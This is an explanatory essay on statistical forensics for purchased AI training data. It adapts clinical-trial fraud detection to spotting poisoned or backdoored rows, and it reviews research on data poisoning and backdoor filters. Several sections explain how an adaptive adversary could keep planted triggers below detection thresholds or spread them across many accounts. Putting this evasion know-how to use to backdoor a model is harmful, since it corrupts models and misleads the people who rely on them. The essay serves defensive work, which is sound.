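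The buyer would see this excess if the preferred response came first in every pair of one group of 600 and in half of the other 9,400. He can look for such a group by repeating the test for each contributor, topic or date. If one contributor supplied 1,000 pairs and 800 of them have the preferred response first, that contributor accounts for the whole excess.

This need not be manipulation. In a trial, allocation cannot affect patients' ages because they are fixed beforehand. But judges may choose between responses after they have been ordered, and may favour whichever they see first. The test is reliable only if the seller shuffled the pairs after the judging. Otherwise the buyer should test something fixed before the ordering, such as which model wrote each response.

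Correct answers in a multiple-choice dataset can be spread too evenly across the letters, as well as too unevenly, for random placement to be plausible. With 4,000 questions and four options, random placement would make each letter correct about 1,000 times, but the chance of exactly 1,000 each is about 4 in a million. If the counts are exactly equal, someone probably balanced the letters deliberately, which is harmless.

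If a seller also says that the rows were divided into training and test sets at random, the buyer can compare the two sets as Carlisle compared groups of patients. Suppose a tenth of the rows are in the test set, and an unusual phrase appears in 200 rows, all of them in the training set. If each row was assigned independently, the probability that all 200 would land in the training set is $0.9^{200}$, or less than one in a billion. The pattern matters because a buyer who evaluates the fine-tuned model only on the supplied test set would not see how it responds to the phrase.

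The correlation objection applies here too. If the 200 rows came from one document, and the seller kept each document's rows together, the probability is 90% instead of one in a billion. But a buyer who has the rows and knows which document each came from can account for the correlations without guessing at them. He can randomly reassign whole documents to the two sets thousands of times and count how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. Every reassignment preserves the relationships within the rows. Carlisle similarly told Senn that individual patient data would solve the correlation problem in trials.

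### Why a pass says little

An adaptive adversary can pass these tests by actually randomising the order, letters and split, which takes almost no effort. The adversary can then no longer use these features to influence the model, but false statements, planted triggers and skewed selections can remain.

A buyer can get the same protection without any test by shuffling the responses and options and making a new split. The original arrangement is still worth testing first, because if it fails, either the seller's description is wrong or something went wrong in preparing the data.

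### Asking for the full data

Carlisle's audit suggests that a buyer may gain more from better access to the data than from a more sophisticated statistic. The buyer already has the finished rows, but these have often been filtered, as in the Olmo 3 data. The buyer cannot tell from the surviving responses alone whether the filter favoured correct answers or answers that mention a particular product. The rejected responses and the filtering rules would let the buyer compare what the seller kept with what they discarded. Contributor identifiers, timestamps and the instructions given to the generating model would also help.

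Sellers may be more willing to provide raw records before a sale than after it. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports that researchers supplied patient records for 59 of 68 trials (87%) when *Anaesthesia* requested them during review, although most of their manuscripts had not said whether the data were available. The request also prompted researchers from six trials to report errors in their own manuscripts.

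A dishonest seller can also invent the rejected responses and records, so full access is most useful when the buyer can independently check some of the material, for example by running a sample of the prompts through the model the seller says it used.

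## A fraudulent trial centre found by comparing centres

Large clinical trials recruit patients at many hospitals and clinics, called centres, which all follow the same protocol. Data from different centres should therefore look similar, and a tester can search for a centre that stands out. Statisticians call this central statistical monitoring. American and European drug regulators recommend it, according to a review by Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025), *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*.

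The Second European Stroke Prevention Study tested aspirin and another drug on 7,040 patients at 60 centres between 1989 and 1995. One centre enrolled 438 people, most of whom had the disease but never received the drugs. The blood samples it sent in were mixtures of blood from a few people. The organisers excluded the centre's data, and a court later convicted the investigator.

In *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the trial's database. The analysts did not know which centre had committed the fraud, or its nature or extent. Their software ran 838 tests on every centre. Of these, 337 checked missing data and reporting rates, 319 compared categorical data and 167 compared measurements such as blood pressure. Only two examined correlations.

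### Allowing for ordinary differences

Honest centres differ because they treat different patients and use different equipment. A mixed-effects model allows for this. Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2014), in *Linear mixed-effects models for central statistical monitoring of multicenter clinical trials*, write the measurement for patient $j$ at centre $i$ as

$$y_{ij} = \mu + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_{ij},$$

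where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\gamma_i$ is the centre's own departure from it, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the patient's departure from the centre's average. If the two kinds of departure have standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$, the average of $N$ patients at one centre has variance

$$\sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{N}.$$

Adding patients shrinks the second term but not the first. In one trial, Desmet and colleagues estimated that patients' heights had a standard deviation of 9.48 cm within centres, with a further standard deviation of 3.55 cm between centres. Suppose the 50 patients at one centre are on average 5 cm taller than the overall mean. A test that ignores differences between centres has a standard error of 1.3 cm, which places this centre 3.7 standard errors from the mean. The mixed-effects model has a standard error of 3.8 cm, which places it only 1.3 standard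 errors away.

Niangoran, Journot and colleagues (2023) measured how much this matters in *Performance of four centralized statistical monitoring methods for early detection*. In simulated trials with ten centres of 50 patients each, a plain t-test wrongly flagged at least 55% of the honest centres. The mixed-effects model wrongly flagged fewer than 10%, but it also missed more of the centres with inflated averages. It caught 81% of centres whose average was 40% too high, and only 26% of those whose average was 20% too high.

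### One score for each centre

The software used on the stroke trial combines a centre's p-values by taking a weighted average of their logarithms,

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j \ln p_{ij}}{\sum_j w_j},$$

with smaller weights $w_j$ for tests that largely repeat one another. It then uses resampling to convert this average into an overall p-value, $P$. The centre's score is $-\log_{10} P$, so a score of 1.3 corresponds to a p-value of 0.05 and a score of 4 to 0.0001. Five centres scored above 1.3:

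| Centre | Patients | Score | p-value | Main peculiarities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 113 | 5.00 | 0.00001 | Older patients with more diseases |
| B (fraud) | 438 | 4.14 | 0.00007 | Too little variation in laboratory results and vital signs; no minor side effects reported |
| C | 15 | 1.55 | 0.028 | Odd vital signs; two fatal strokes |
| D | 137 | 1.51 | 0.031 | More disabled patients; frequent errors in taking the drugs |
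| E | 143 | 1.46 | 0.035 | More coexisting illnesses; half the patients dropped out |

The fraudulent centre ranked second. The discrepancies at the centre ranked first were innocent, because its unusual patients accounted for all of them. The other three centres may have been flagged by chance, since a 5% threshold should flag about three of 60 honest centres. A Bonferroni correction would leave only A and B. The software's developers left this correction out because they would rather inspect too many centres than too few, as *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2024) explains.

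### How strong the evidence is

Several of the researchers who reanalysed the stroke trial work for CluePoints, which sells the software and uses this case to promote it. They report that when they repeated the analysis on earlier versions of the database, the fraudulent centre first crossed the threshold in May 1991, with a quarter of its data entered. The trial's own team did not examine the centre's data statistically until June 1992.

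That 13-month lead is a generous estimate. In May 1991 the centre ranked fourth, with a p-value of 0.018, and about one in 60 honest centres would do as badly by chance. By February 1992 it ranked second, with a p-value of 0.001, which would have been a much stronger reason for an inspection. De Viron and colleagues also acknowledge that they used cleaned data, which may have made the fraud easier to detect.

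Fronc and colleagues tabulate 13 papers on established methods, only three of which used unaltered data from trials with known fraud. Two of those three used this same stroke trial, and the second of these two is *A computationally simple central monitoring procedure* by van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues (2017). Their procedure runs seven analyses, each of which flags about 10% of centres, and treats a centre with three or more flags as potentially fraudulent. If the analyses were independent, about 2.6% of honest centres would get three or more flags. The procedure found the fraudulent centre in most of its repeated runs, using only data collected before treatment.

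The third paper, *Central statistical monitoring* (2013), used a trial in which 9 of 109 centres had fabricated data. Its risk scores had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95, but the researchers had built the scores on those same centres. They also checked the scores on a second trial that contained no fabrication, which could reveal false positives but not missed fraud.

Kuzman, Bezlepko and colleagues (2014) used a score of this kind during a study of pneumonia treatment, *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*. They scored 253 sites for signs of fabrication and telephoned the 14 with the highest scores. Two refused to be interviewed and two could not dispel the suspicion, so the researchers excluded all four, although nobody established whether they had committed fraud. The other ten gave plausible answers and stayed in the study.

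### Contributors as centres

In a training dataset, the centres could be the people who wrote the rows, the annotators who labelled them, the batches they arrived in, or the models that generated them. Dataset builders already make simple comparisons like this. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) had eight crowd workers label each Reddit post and removed anyone who agreed with the majority of the other seven less than 25% of the time. This catches people who label without reading, but it would miss someone who changes a few chosen labels and does the rest properly.

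Suppose 40 contributors each write 500 rows of an instruction dataset. On average, 5% of their responses refuse the request, or 25 per contributor, but one contributor has only 5 refusals (1%). A buyer of the dataset might worry that this contributor's rows would teach a model to comply with harmful requests.

If every contributor had the same underlying rate, the number of refusals would have a standard deviation of

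$$\sqrt{500 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} = 4.9.$$

This contributor is 4.1 standard deviations below average, with an exact two-sided p-value of about 2 in a million. That looks damning even after correcting for 40 contributors.

But honest contributors don't all have the same rate. Some get more sensitive topics, and some are more cautious. For percentages, the counterpart of the mixed-effects model is the beta-binomial model, which Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2016) describe in *Use of the beta-binomial model for central statistical monitoring*. Each contributor has an individual rate, drawn from a distribution around the average $\mu$, and the count in $n$ rows has variance

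$$n\mu(1-\mu)\,[1+(n-1)\rho].$$

The parameter $\rho$ measures how much the individual rates differ. In clinical trials it is typically between 0.01 and 0.05. The verdict on the contributor depends heavily on it:

| $\rho$ | Standard deviation of individual rates | p-value for 5 refusals | Honest contributors in 40 expected to look this extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.000002 | 0.00007 |
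| 0.001 | 0.7 percentage points | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 2.2 percentage points | 0.03 | 1.2 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 percentage points | 0.42 | 17 |

At 0.01, the buyer should expect about one honest contributor to look this unusual. The correction can matter as much in practice. In a trial with 37 centres, Desmet and colleagues found one where 19% of laboratory values were missing, compared with 11% overall. Allowing for variation between centres raised its p-value from about 1 in 70 billion to 0.002.

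The buyer can estimate $\rho$ from the contributors themselves and test many other features in the same way, such as response length, topics and error rates. Comparing contributors within each topic would remove some innocent differences, like a low refusal rate from a contributor who wrote only about cooking.

### Why this design suits training data

This may be the most transferable of the forensic designs, because the rest of the dataset serves as the null model. The buyer doesn't need a theoretical law or many honest reference datasets from sellers with similar methods. If all 40 contributors used a language model to draft their responses, as is now common, they share its style, so that style no longer causes a false alarm when one contributor is compared with the other 39.

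Comparing sources can also reveal planted rows that are too few to notice in an average over the whole dataset. In the earlier example, 250 planted rows containing a common phrase raised its count in a million rows by only 0.75 standard deviations. Suppose the million rows came from 2,000 contributors with 500 rows each, and one contributor planted all 250. That contributor would have about 275 rows with the phrase instead of the usual 50. Even with $\rho$ at 0.05, the excess is 6.6 standard deviations.

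### When the comparison works

This comparison needs a dataset with several independent sources. De Viron and colleagues advise using their method only in trials with at least five centres. With two sources, such as the two models that generated much of the Olmo 3 reasoning data, a difference doesn't show which is unusual. A buyer who has several datasets from one model can instead check whether they are consistent with each other. Forty contributors may also be less independent than they appear. If 35 of them used the same chatbot, the five who wrote by hand would stand out.

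Manipulated sources also have to be a minority, and for the mixed-effects test a small one. Suppose a share $w$ of the centres all have averages that are too high by the same large amount $\delta$. They pull up the overall mean, so they lie only $(1-w)\delta$ above it, and they inflate the standard deviation between centres to about $\delta\sqrt{w(1-w)}$. At the 5% level the test can flag them only if

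$$\frac{(1-w)\,\delta}{\delta\sqrt{w(1-w)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-w}{w}} > 1.96,$$

which requires $w$ to be below about 20.65%. If nine of 40 contributors shared the same very large shift, the test would miss all nine. In simulations by Desmet and colleagues, estimates based on the median coped much better when 30% of the data were contaminated, but they flagged more honest data when only 2% were.

In principle, a learner can tolerate more manipulation than this test can. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* that a suitable training method can approach the best possible model if fewer than half the sources are manipulated and each source supplies enough data. Their proof assumes that all honest sources draw from the same distribution, which real contributors do not. No training method can offer the same guarantee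 if the buyer merges the sources and discards the source labels.

False labels would also hide the difference in the refusal example. If the seller had spread the unusual contributor's 500 rows evenly over all 40 names, each name would have, on average, only half a refusal fewer than expected.

### Records of where rows came from

Provenance records, which document where data came from and what happened to it afterwards, can make source labels more trustworthy. Many current records are informal. *TAIBOM* (2025) notes that model cards, the descriptive sheets that accompany many models, have no signatures and no way to check whether anyone has altered the data. It proposes signed dataset records that include a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file does. In *AIBoMGen* (2026), the training platform writes the record instead of the developer. It acts as a neutral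 third party, logging and signing the datasets, settings and outputs during training.

Such records identify whole datasets, but comparing contributors requires a source for every row. A signature also can't show whether the seller made up contributor names before signing. Records are more useful if an independent platform signs each contribution on arrival, before the seller can rearrange the data. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which proposes checks on signed claims about training, acknowledges that the assurance they provide depends on how widely suppliers adopt such records, and that subtle backdoors may still need separate tests.

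The rows themselves offer a partial check on the labels. Real contributors differ, so invented labels may make them look too alike, as fabricated baseline tables do with groups of patients. For the 40 contributors, let $x_i$ be the number of refusals by contributor $i$. The sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{40} \frac{(x_i-25)^2}{23.75}$$

would average about 39 if the seller had assigned names to rows at random, but about 234 if the contributors were real and $\rho$ were 0.01. A sum near 39 could also mean that the contributors followed strict instructions on refusals, so the buyer should repeat the check on features such as sentence length, which instructions rarely fix.

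### Manipulators with many accounts

An adaptive adversary with one account has to keep every measured feature within the normal range for contributors, which limits what the adversary can do with 500 rows. Spreading the manipulation over many accounts weakens the signal in each. If 250 contributors each planted one of the 250 rows, each would average less than one extra row with the phrase, and no comparison of individual contributors would find them.

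The adversary then has to control many accounts that pass for separate people, or corrupt a step that handles everyone's rows. Controlling many accounts takes more work, and the accounts may resemble one another in their wording or working hours. A buyer can look for these similarities by comparing contributors in pairs instead of comparing each with the average, as Kuriakose and Robbins did with survey respondents.

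A seller who writes the whole dataset can avoid being caught by a comparison of contributors. He can apply the same manipulation to every row and divide the rows among invented contributors with plausible differences. The buyer then has no honest majority to compare them with and has to find reference data elsewhere.

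## Words that predict labels too well in classification datasets

Comparing contributors does not help when one seller wrote the whole dataset. If the rows have labels, however, a buyer can look for correlations between the text and the labels, because a backdoor ties some feature of the text to a label. Researchers developed a test for such correlations to find accidental flaws in datasets made in good faith, and others later used it against backdoors.

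### The z-statistic

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that if a task requires real understanding of language, no single word should carry information about the label. The word "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews than in negative ones, but it can also be sarcastic or follow a "not", so a competent reader judges the sentence as a whole. A model that relies on the word has learned how reviewers tend to write rather than how to understand a review.

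The argument supplies a null model. If a word appears in $n$ rows, the share of those rows with a given label should be $p_0$, the same for every word. The test compares this with the observed share $\hat{p}$:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p}-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

Suppose a dataset has two equally common labels, so $p_0$ is 0.5, and a word appears 200 times, 190 of them under "negative". Then $z$ is $0.45/\sqrt{0.25/200}$, or about 12.7. With 50,000 different words to test, a Bonferroni correction at the 1% level puts the threshold near 5.2, far below this word's $z$. A word that appears 20 times, 19 of them under "negative", has the same share but a $z$ of only 4.0, so the test doesn't flag it. With balanced labels, $z$ can't exceed $\sqrt{n}$, so a word that appears fewer than 28 times can't reach the threshold.

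When labels are unbalanced, the test is much better at finding words tied to the rare label. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) applied it to about 5,000 statements that experts had judged plausible or implausible. Only about 22% were plausible, so the paper used each label's actual share as $p_0$. It also ignored words that appeared fewer than 20 times. With these shares, a word that appears 20 times has a $z$ of 8.4 if it always appears under "plausible", but only 2.4 if it always appears under "implausible".

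### Artefacts that nobody planted

Gardner and colleagues tested SNLI, a widely used dataset in which each row has two sentences and a label for whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They set $p_0$ to one third and corrected for testing 28,000 words, but a very large number of words still crossed the threshold. "Nobody" almost always appeared with the "contradiction" label, probably because a sentence about nobody easily contradicts a sentence about somebody. Even "for" and "to" were linked to "neutral", and "there" and "near" to "entailment".

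Researchers call such accidental correlations dataset artefacts. Earlier work ranked words by how strongly they predicted a label, and used arbitrary cut-offs to keep words that occur only once from topping the list. This ranking still misses common words with a slight bias towards one label. The z-statistic accounts for both strength and frequency in a single test.

Models learn the slight biases too. Gardner and colleagues gave a model trained on SNLI single words in place of sentence pairs. For each label, the model's confidence in that label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher on the 50 words with the highest $z$ than on the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

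They also worked out how an artefact grows. Imagine that people start with balanced examples but reject a share $r$ of the negative ones that contain "amazing". The share of positive examples among the remaining "amazing" rows is then

$$\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If dataset builders reject 10% of the examples that pair a word with one of two equally likely labels, the word appears with the other label 52.6% of the time. In a test against 50%, $z$ is only about 1 after 400 occurrences of the word, but 5.3 after 10,000. Collecting more data in the same way makes the bias easier to detect but does not remove it. When Gardner and colleagues repeated their analysis on about a quarter of SNLI, they found far fewer artefacts.

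Almost any common word in a large honest dataset will correlate significantly with a label, which is a problem for a forensic tester. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar to show that words will correlate with labels in all but very rare circumstances. A word can correlate with the label even if changing the word would never change the label, and can fail to correlate even if changing it would. Eisenstein concludes that finding the harmful correlations takes knowledge of the subject.

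### A filter for backdoors

Even if accidental artefacts are everywhere, planted ones may be more extreme. *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a filter based on this idea. The filter calculates $z$ for every word and label, and treats a word as suspicious if its score is at least 18 standard deviations from the average score. It then deletes every row that has both the word and the associated label. It needs no trained model or reference data.

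The researchers tested the method on four datasets: film reviews (SST-2), offensive posts (OLID), news topics (AG News), and questions paired with sentences that may answer them (QNLI). In each, they poisoned 20% of the training data in one of three ways. The first attack inserted rare, meaningless words, the second inserted a fixed sentence, and the third rewrote the text in an unusual grammatical form. The poisoned rows all carried the label the attacker wanted the trigger to produce.

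The table gives each filter's false acceptance rate (the share of poisoned rows it misses). For the word filter, it also gives the false rejection rate (the share of clean rows it deletes). The last two columns show older methods that look for rows that produce unusual activations (internal numbers) in a model trained on the poisoned data.

| Dataset | Trigger | Word filter: missed | Word filter: clean rows deleted | Clustering: missed | Principal components: missed |
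|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Rare words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% | 66.2% |
| SST-2 | Sentence | 0.0% | 24.6% | 2.5% | 64.8% |
| SST-2 | Grammar | 1.2% | 26.5% | 0.7% | 59.7% |
| OLID | Rare words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 68.9% |
| OLID | Sentence | 0.0% | 3.9% | 100.0% | 75.4% |
| OLID | Grammar | 1.2% | 1.1% | 25.0% | 81.1% |
| AG News | Rare words | 0.0% | 3.6% | 99.4% | 50.6% |
| AG News | Sentence | 0.0% | 5.5% | 100.0% | 66.1% |
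| AG News | Grammar | 25.9% | 12.1% | 99.2% | 56.3% |
| QNLI | Rare words | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
| QNLI | Sentence | 0.0% | 0.3% | 31.5% | 77.1% |
| QNLI | Grammar | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.6% | 71.6% |

The word filter found every inserted word and sentence. It also found most of the rewritten texts, whose trigger was a grammatical form rather than a particular word, presumably because that form tends to use certain words. Clustering worked well on two datasets and hardly at all on the other two. Principal components always missed at least half of the poisoned rows.

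The share of clean rows that the filter deleted varied widely. The sentence planted in the film reviews used ordinary words, including "movie", which is probably why the filter also deleted a quarter of the clean rows. These deletions had little effect on the finished model's accuracy. Even with a stricter filter that also tested grammatical patterns and kept only 56% to 81% of all rows, accuracy on normal text fell by less than 0.2 percentage points on average.

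### The rows that remain

The weakest result was for the rewritten news stories, where the word filter missed 25.9% of the poisoned rows. Adding the grammatical patterns cut this to 7.2%, but a model trained on the filtered data still gave the attacker's label for 99.5% of texts with the trigger, compared with 99.8% without any filter. The remaining poisoned rows, about 2% of the data by He and colleagues' estimate, were enough for the attack to work.

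The same gap between detection and protection appears in image datasets. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied a backdoor created only by changing 3% of the labels in a set of 50,000 images. They retrained the model after every audit instead of stopping at a detection score. One audit had a better detection score on two of four pairs of classes but left more than twice as much of the attack intact. Past a certain point, catching more of the altered labels did not weaken the backdoor further. A detection rate of 92% is therefore weak evidence of safety unless it is also known how many rows the backdoor needs.

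The best evidence on how many planted documents an attack needs comes from Souly and colleagues, who found that about 250 can be enough, whatever the size of the model. In their fine-tuning experiments, the success of a given number of planted rows barely changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 rows to 100,000. They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model, through its public interface. They conclude that attacks become easier as datasets grow, because there are more places to insert a document while the number required stays nearly constant. They call for defences that work against a constant number of planted examples.

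### Would the filter find 250 rows?

A manipulator seems to need a poisoning rate far below 20%. In the film reviews, 20% is about 13,500 rows. With balanced labels, a word found only in those rows would have a $z$ of about 116, which no word is likely to approach unless it was planted.

He et al. also tried lower poisoning rates with the grammatical trigger. At 5%, the word filter missed 0.7% of the poisoned rows in both datasets they tested and deleted only 0.1% of the clean ones. At 1%, it missed 17.1% in the film reviews and 0.4% in QNLI, and deleted about a fifth of the clean rows in each. After this filtering, the attack succeeded 38% of the time on film reviews, down from 76%, and 4% on QNLI, down from 87%. Clustering missed 99.3% of the poisoned QNLI rows at the same rate. These results are encouraging, but a 1% rate still means about 670 poisoned rows in the film reviews and 1,000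 in QNLI.

The cut-off of 18 standard deviations would miss a trigger that appears only in 250 planted rows. If words had no true link to labels, their z-scores would have a standard deviation of 1, and honest artefacts widen that spread, so a word needs a $z$ of at least 18 to be suspicious. If the labels are balanced, a word that always appears with the same label needs 324 occurrences to reach 18, and the trigger's 250 occurrences give it a $z$ of only 15.8. The buyer could lower the cut-off to 5.2, but would then also flag the many honest artefacts that Gardner and colleagues found.

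Still, the z-statistic has an advantage over a simple count, because the size of the dataset doesn't matter directly. What matters is how many honest rows contain the same word. If $k$ planted rows join $m$ honest rows with balanced labels, then

$$z = \frac{k}{\sqrt{m+k}}.$$

If 250 planted rows contain the trigger word, $z$ is 7.1 when 1,000 clean rows also contain it and 2.5 when 10,000 do. He et al. found that their filter worked equally well for rare and common trigger words, but they did not report this comparison at low poisoning rates, where the number of clean rows containing the word matters most.

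*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested two filters that look for strange text, with 5% of the data poisoned. One scored how unlikely each input was under a language model, and the other scored how badly a partly trained model predicted each output. Both found few poisoned rows at a 5% false positive rate, because the poisoned rows tended to be more predictable than the clean ones.

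### Planted or natural?

Lowering the cut-off would matter less if a tester could tell planted correlations from natural ones. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that testers can't do this without further assumptions. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels alone. A model trained on the altered dataset was more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. Yet pictures of cats in hats are plausible and correctly labelled, and a dataset could contain them for innocent reasons.

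A feature can act like a backdoor trigger even if nobody planted it. Adding a tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a model trained on the original ImageNet classify the whole picture as "tennis ball". Similarly, adding the word "nobody" can push a model trained on SNLI towards "contradiction". A statistic calculated from the rows would be the same whether the dataset's writers produced the pattern by habit or by design.

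Every defence therefore assumes something about the attack or the clean data, and fails when that assumption is false. Khaddaj and colleagues give several examples. Methods that look for unusual activations assume that poisoned and clean rows have separate activations, but an adaptive adversary can make them overlap. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Others assume that poisoned rows make the model perform worse on clean data, but correctly labelled poisoned rows don't have to.

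They propose assuming instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average score on examples with a feature when $k$ of its training examples have that feature. The feature's strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

the effect of one more such example. The attraction of this definition is that an effective backdoor must be strong at some value of $k$, because the model has to go from ignoring the trigger to obeying it. If some natural feature is stronger still, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and the buyer would want to know about it too.

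The method worked well on small images. In eight experiments with 1.5% to 10% of the data poisoned, it raised accuracy on pictures with the trigger from 11–76% to 83–85%. It failed at first in one experiment because half of the poisoned pictures were already enough to produce the backdoor's full effect, so adding another changed nothing and the measured strength was zero. Training on smaller samples solved this. But estimating the strengths required training 100,000 models per experiment, so the method can't serve as a low-compute check before fine-tuning.

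The word filter requires no training, but it similarly assumes that the planted word correlates more strongly with a label than any natural word does. A buyer with honest data for the same task can make a weaker assumption and flag words whose correlation is much stronger than in that data. Knowing who wrote each row can also help. Gardner and colleagues suggest that when many people write a dataset, individual habits average out and shared ones remain. If so, a natural artefact like "nobody" should appear in most contributors' rows, and a correlation that comes almost entirely from one contributor deserves a closer look.

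### Constructing labels for instruction data

An instruction dataset has no fixed labels to correlate with words, because each response is free text. The buyer first has to create labels, for example by having a program mark whether each response refuses the request, whether its tone is positive, and what topic it covers.

Random mistakes by that program are not a serious problem. Suppose 250 rows contain a trigger and all have an attribute that half of honest responses have. If the program marks 10% of rows wrongly, $z$ falls only from 15.8 to 12.6. Testing 50,000 words against 20 attributes instead of one requires a million tests, but raises the corrected threshold only from 5.2 to 5.7. Choosing an attribute that captures the manipulation is harder.

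A tester who marks refusals but doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones would miss a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. If honest responses comply with 95% of all requests, 250 rows that contain the trigger and always comply have a $z$ of only 3.6. Among harmful requests alone, honest responses might comply only 5% of the time, and the same 250 rows would have a $z$ of about 69.

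Some manipulations have no trigger word. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 ordinary rows and 10 planted ones. In the planted rows, the responses to one kind of task mentioned something the attacker had chosen, such as a country. Eleven of the models, each in its most vulnerable configuration, mentioned it in more than 70% of responses to that task. The average across all configurations was 39%, and on other tasks the models mentioned it less than 0.5% of the time.

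A tester could find this only by treating the task as the label and looking for response words that correlate with it. But the planted rows were the only examples of their task, so every word typical of the task would look as suspicious as the country. In a task that asks for poems, "moon" might correlate just as strongly. The buyer needs untampered responses to the same task for comparison.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a way to search without choosing attributes in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a program that breaks a language model's activations down into many thousands of features, which tend to correspond to recognisable concepts such as "mentions of dogs". Jiang and colleagues recorded which of about 61,500 features were present in each text, then looked for pairs that occur together unusually often. Their measure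 is

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln \dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)},$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of texts with feature $i$ and $p(i,j)$ the share with both. It is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that appear only together. To remove obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", they discarded those whose descriptions had similar meanings.

In one test, 10 texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, were hidden among 990 ordinary ones. The method recovered the combinations. A language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

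They then examined 10,000 rows of the instruction data for Tulu 3, an openly documented model. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for hope in the responses, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The fine-tuned model also learned to write it, even in answers to some programming questions. The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that generated the answers, not from an attack, though it is unclear whether the developers wanted Tulu 3 to repeat it.

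A full search of this kind compares every prompt feature with every response feature, about 3.8 billion pairs in all. A Bonferroni correction for that many z-tests would raise the threshold to only 7.0, which 49 rows can reach if the attribute is balanced. The main work is reviewing the legitimate correlations that also pass the threshold.

### What it takes to pass

An adaptive adversary has to keep every tested feature about as strongly associated with the label or attribute as it is in honest data. This generally means planting fewer rows or spreading the influence over features that are each only weakly predictive.

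A backdoor stops working if too few documents contain its trigger, and Souly and colleagues' backdoor failed with 100. They also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding similar clean rows without the trigger can strengthen a backdoor, even though it reduces the share of planted rows. In one experiment they used the outdated bird names that can make a model answer as though it were the nineteenth century. With 600 planted rows alone, a model did so in 8% of its responses to prompts with the trigger. Adding 20,000 clean rows with current bird names raised this to 72%, while the rate without the trigger stayed low.

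The proposed explanation is that a model trained only on planted rows can't learn whether the unusual behaviour belongs to the trigger or the task, because the two always occur together. Clean rows provide the contrast. A minimum number of planted rows was still necessary, and removing the trigger from them made the effect disappear.

The z-statistic depends on the same contrast. If every row contains the trigger, each label's share among rows with the trigger equals its share in the dataset, and $z$ is zero. In the mixture of 600 planted and 20,000 clean rows, a tester who had marked which bird names were outdated would get a $z$ of about 141 for the trigger. A buyer who plans to combine a purchased dataset with other data should therefore test the combination as well as the parts. Testing the combination would not help in another of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, where the planted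 rows were lists of numbers from a model told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, so a tester would have nothing visible to mark.

Less is known about what a manipulator gives up by spreading an association over several words. Sun and colleagues' manipulation needed no trigger word, but it lost some secrecy because anyone who tried the affected task might notice the result. Spreading the influence can also leave a trace in how the words are combined. *SCOUT* (2025) is designed to find triggers that fit naturally into their context. It trains a temporary model on part of the data and measures how strongly each word pushes the model's predictions towards a label, instead of counting words. This can reveal a word whose influence is out of proportion to its meaning, but the buyer must first train a model on the suspect data.

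## Outlier and influence scores for poisoned instructions

Unlike tests on words and labels, outlier tests don't require the tester to choose features to name and count. A program turns each row into a long list of numbers, and the tester looks for rows that lie far from the rest. Influence scores estimate how much each row changed the model's behaviour. Some of these methods work before fine-tuning, but the strongest published results come from models already trained on the suspect data.

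### Outliers among embeddings and activations

A buyer can get the numbers before any fine-tuning from a general-purpose embedding model, which gives similar texts similar numbers. Alternatively, the buyer can train a model on the suspect data and record its activations for each row.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) takes all the rows with one label, such as "positive", and sorts them into two clusters by the activations they produce in a trained model. The model may process planted rows differently because their label depends on the trigger rather than the rest of the text. A cluster much smaller than the other is suspicious. However, the method also splits a clean class in two, for instance into short and long reviews, so the tester still has to judge whether the smaller cluster is natural.

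Spectral signatures give every row a score instead. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, find the direction $v$ in which the activations of rows with the same label vary most. If $h_i$ is the list of activations for row $i$ and $\bar h$ is the average for that label, the score is

$$\tau_i = \big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

the squared distance from the average along the main direction of variation. The tester removes the rows with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest. The method is still in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) applies it without the square, which is risky because a direction has no natural sign, and the planted rows may all have large negative values.

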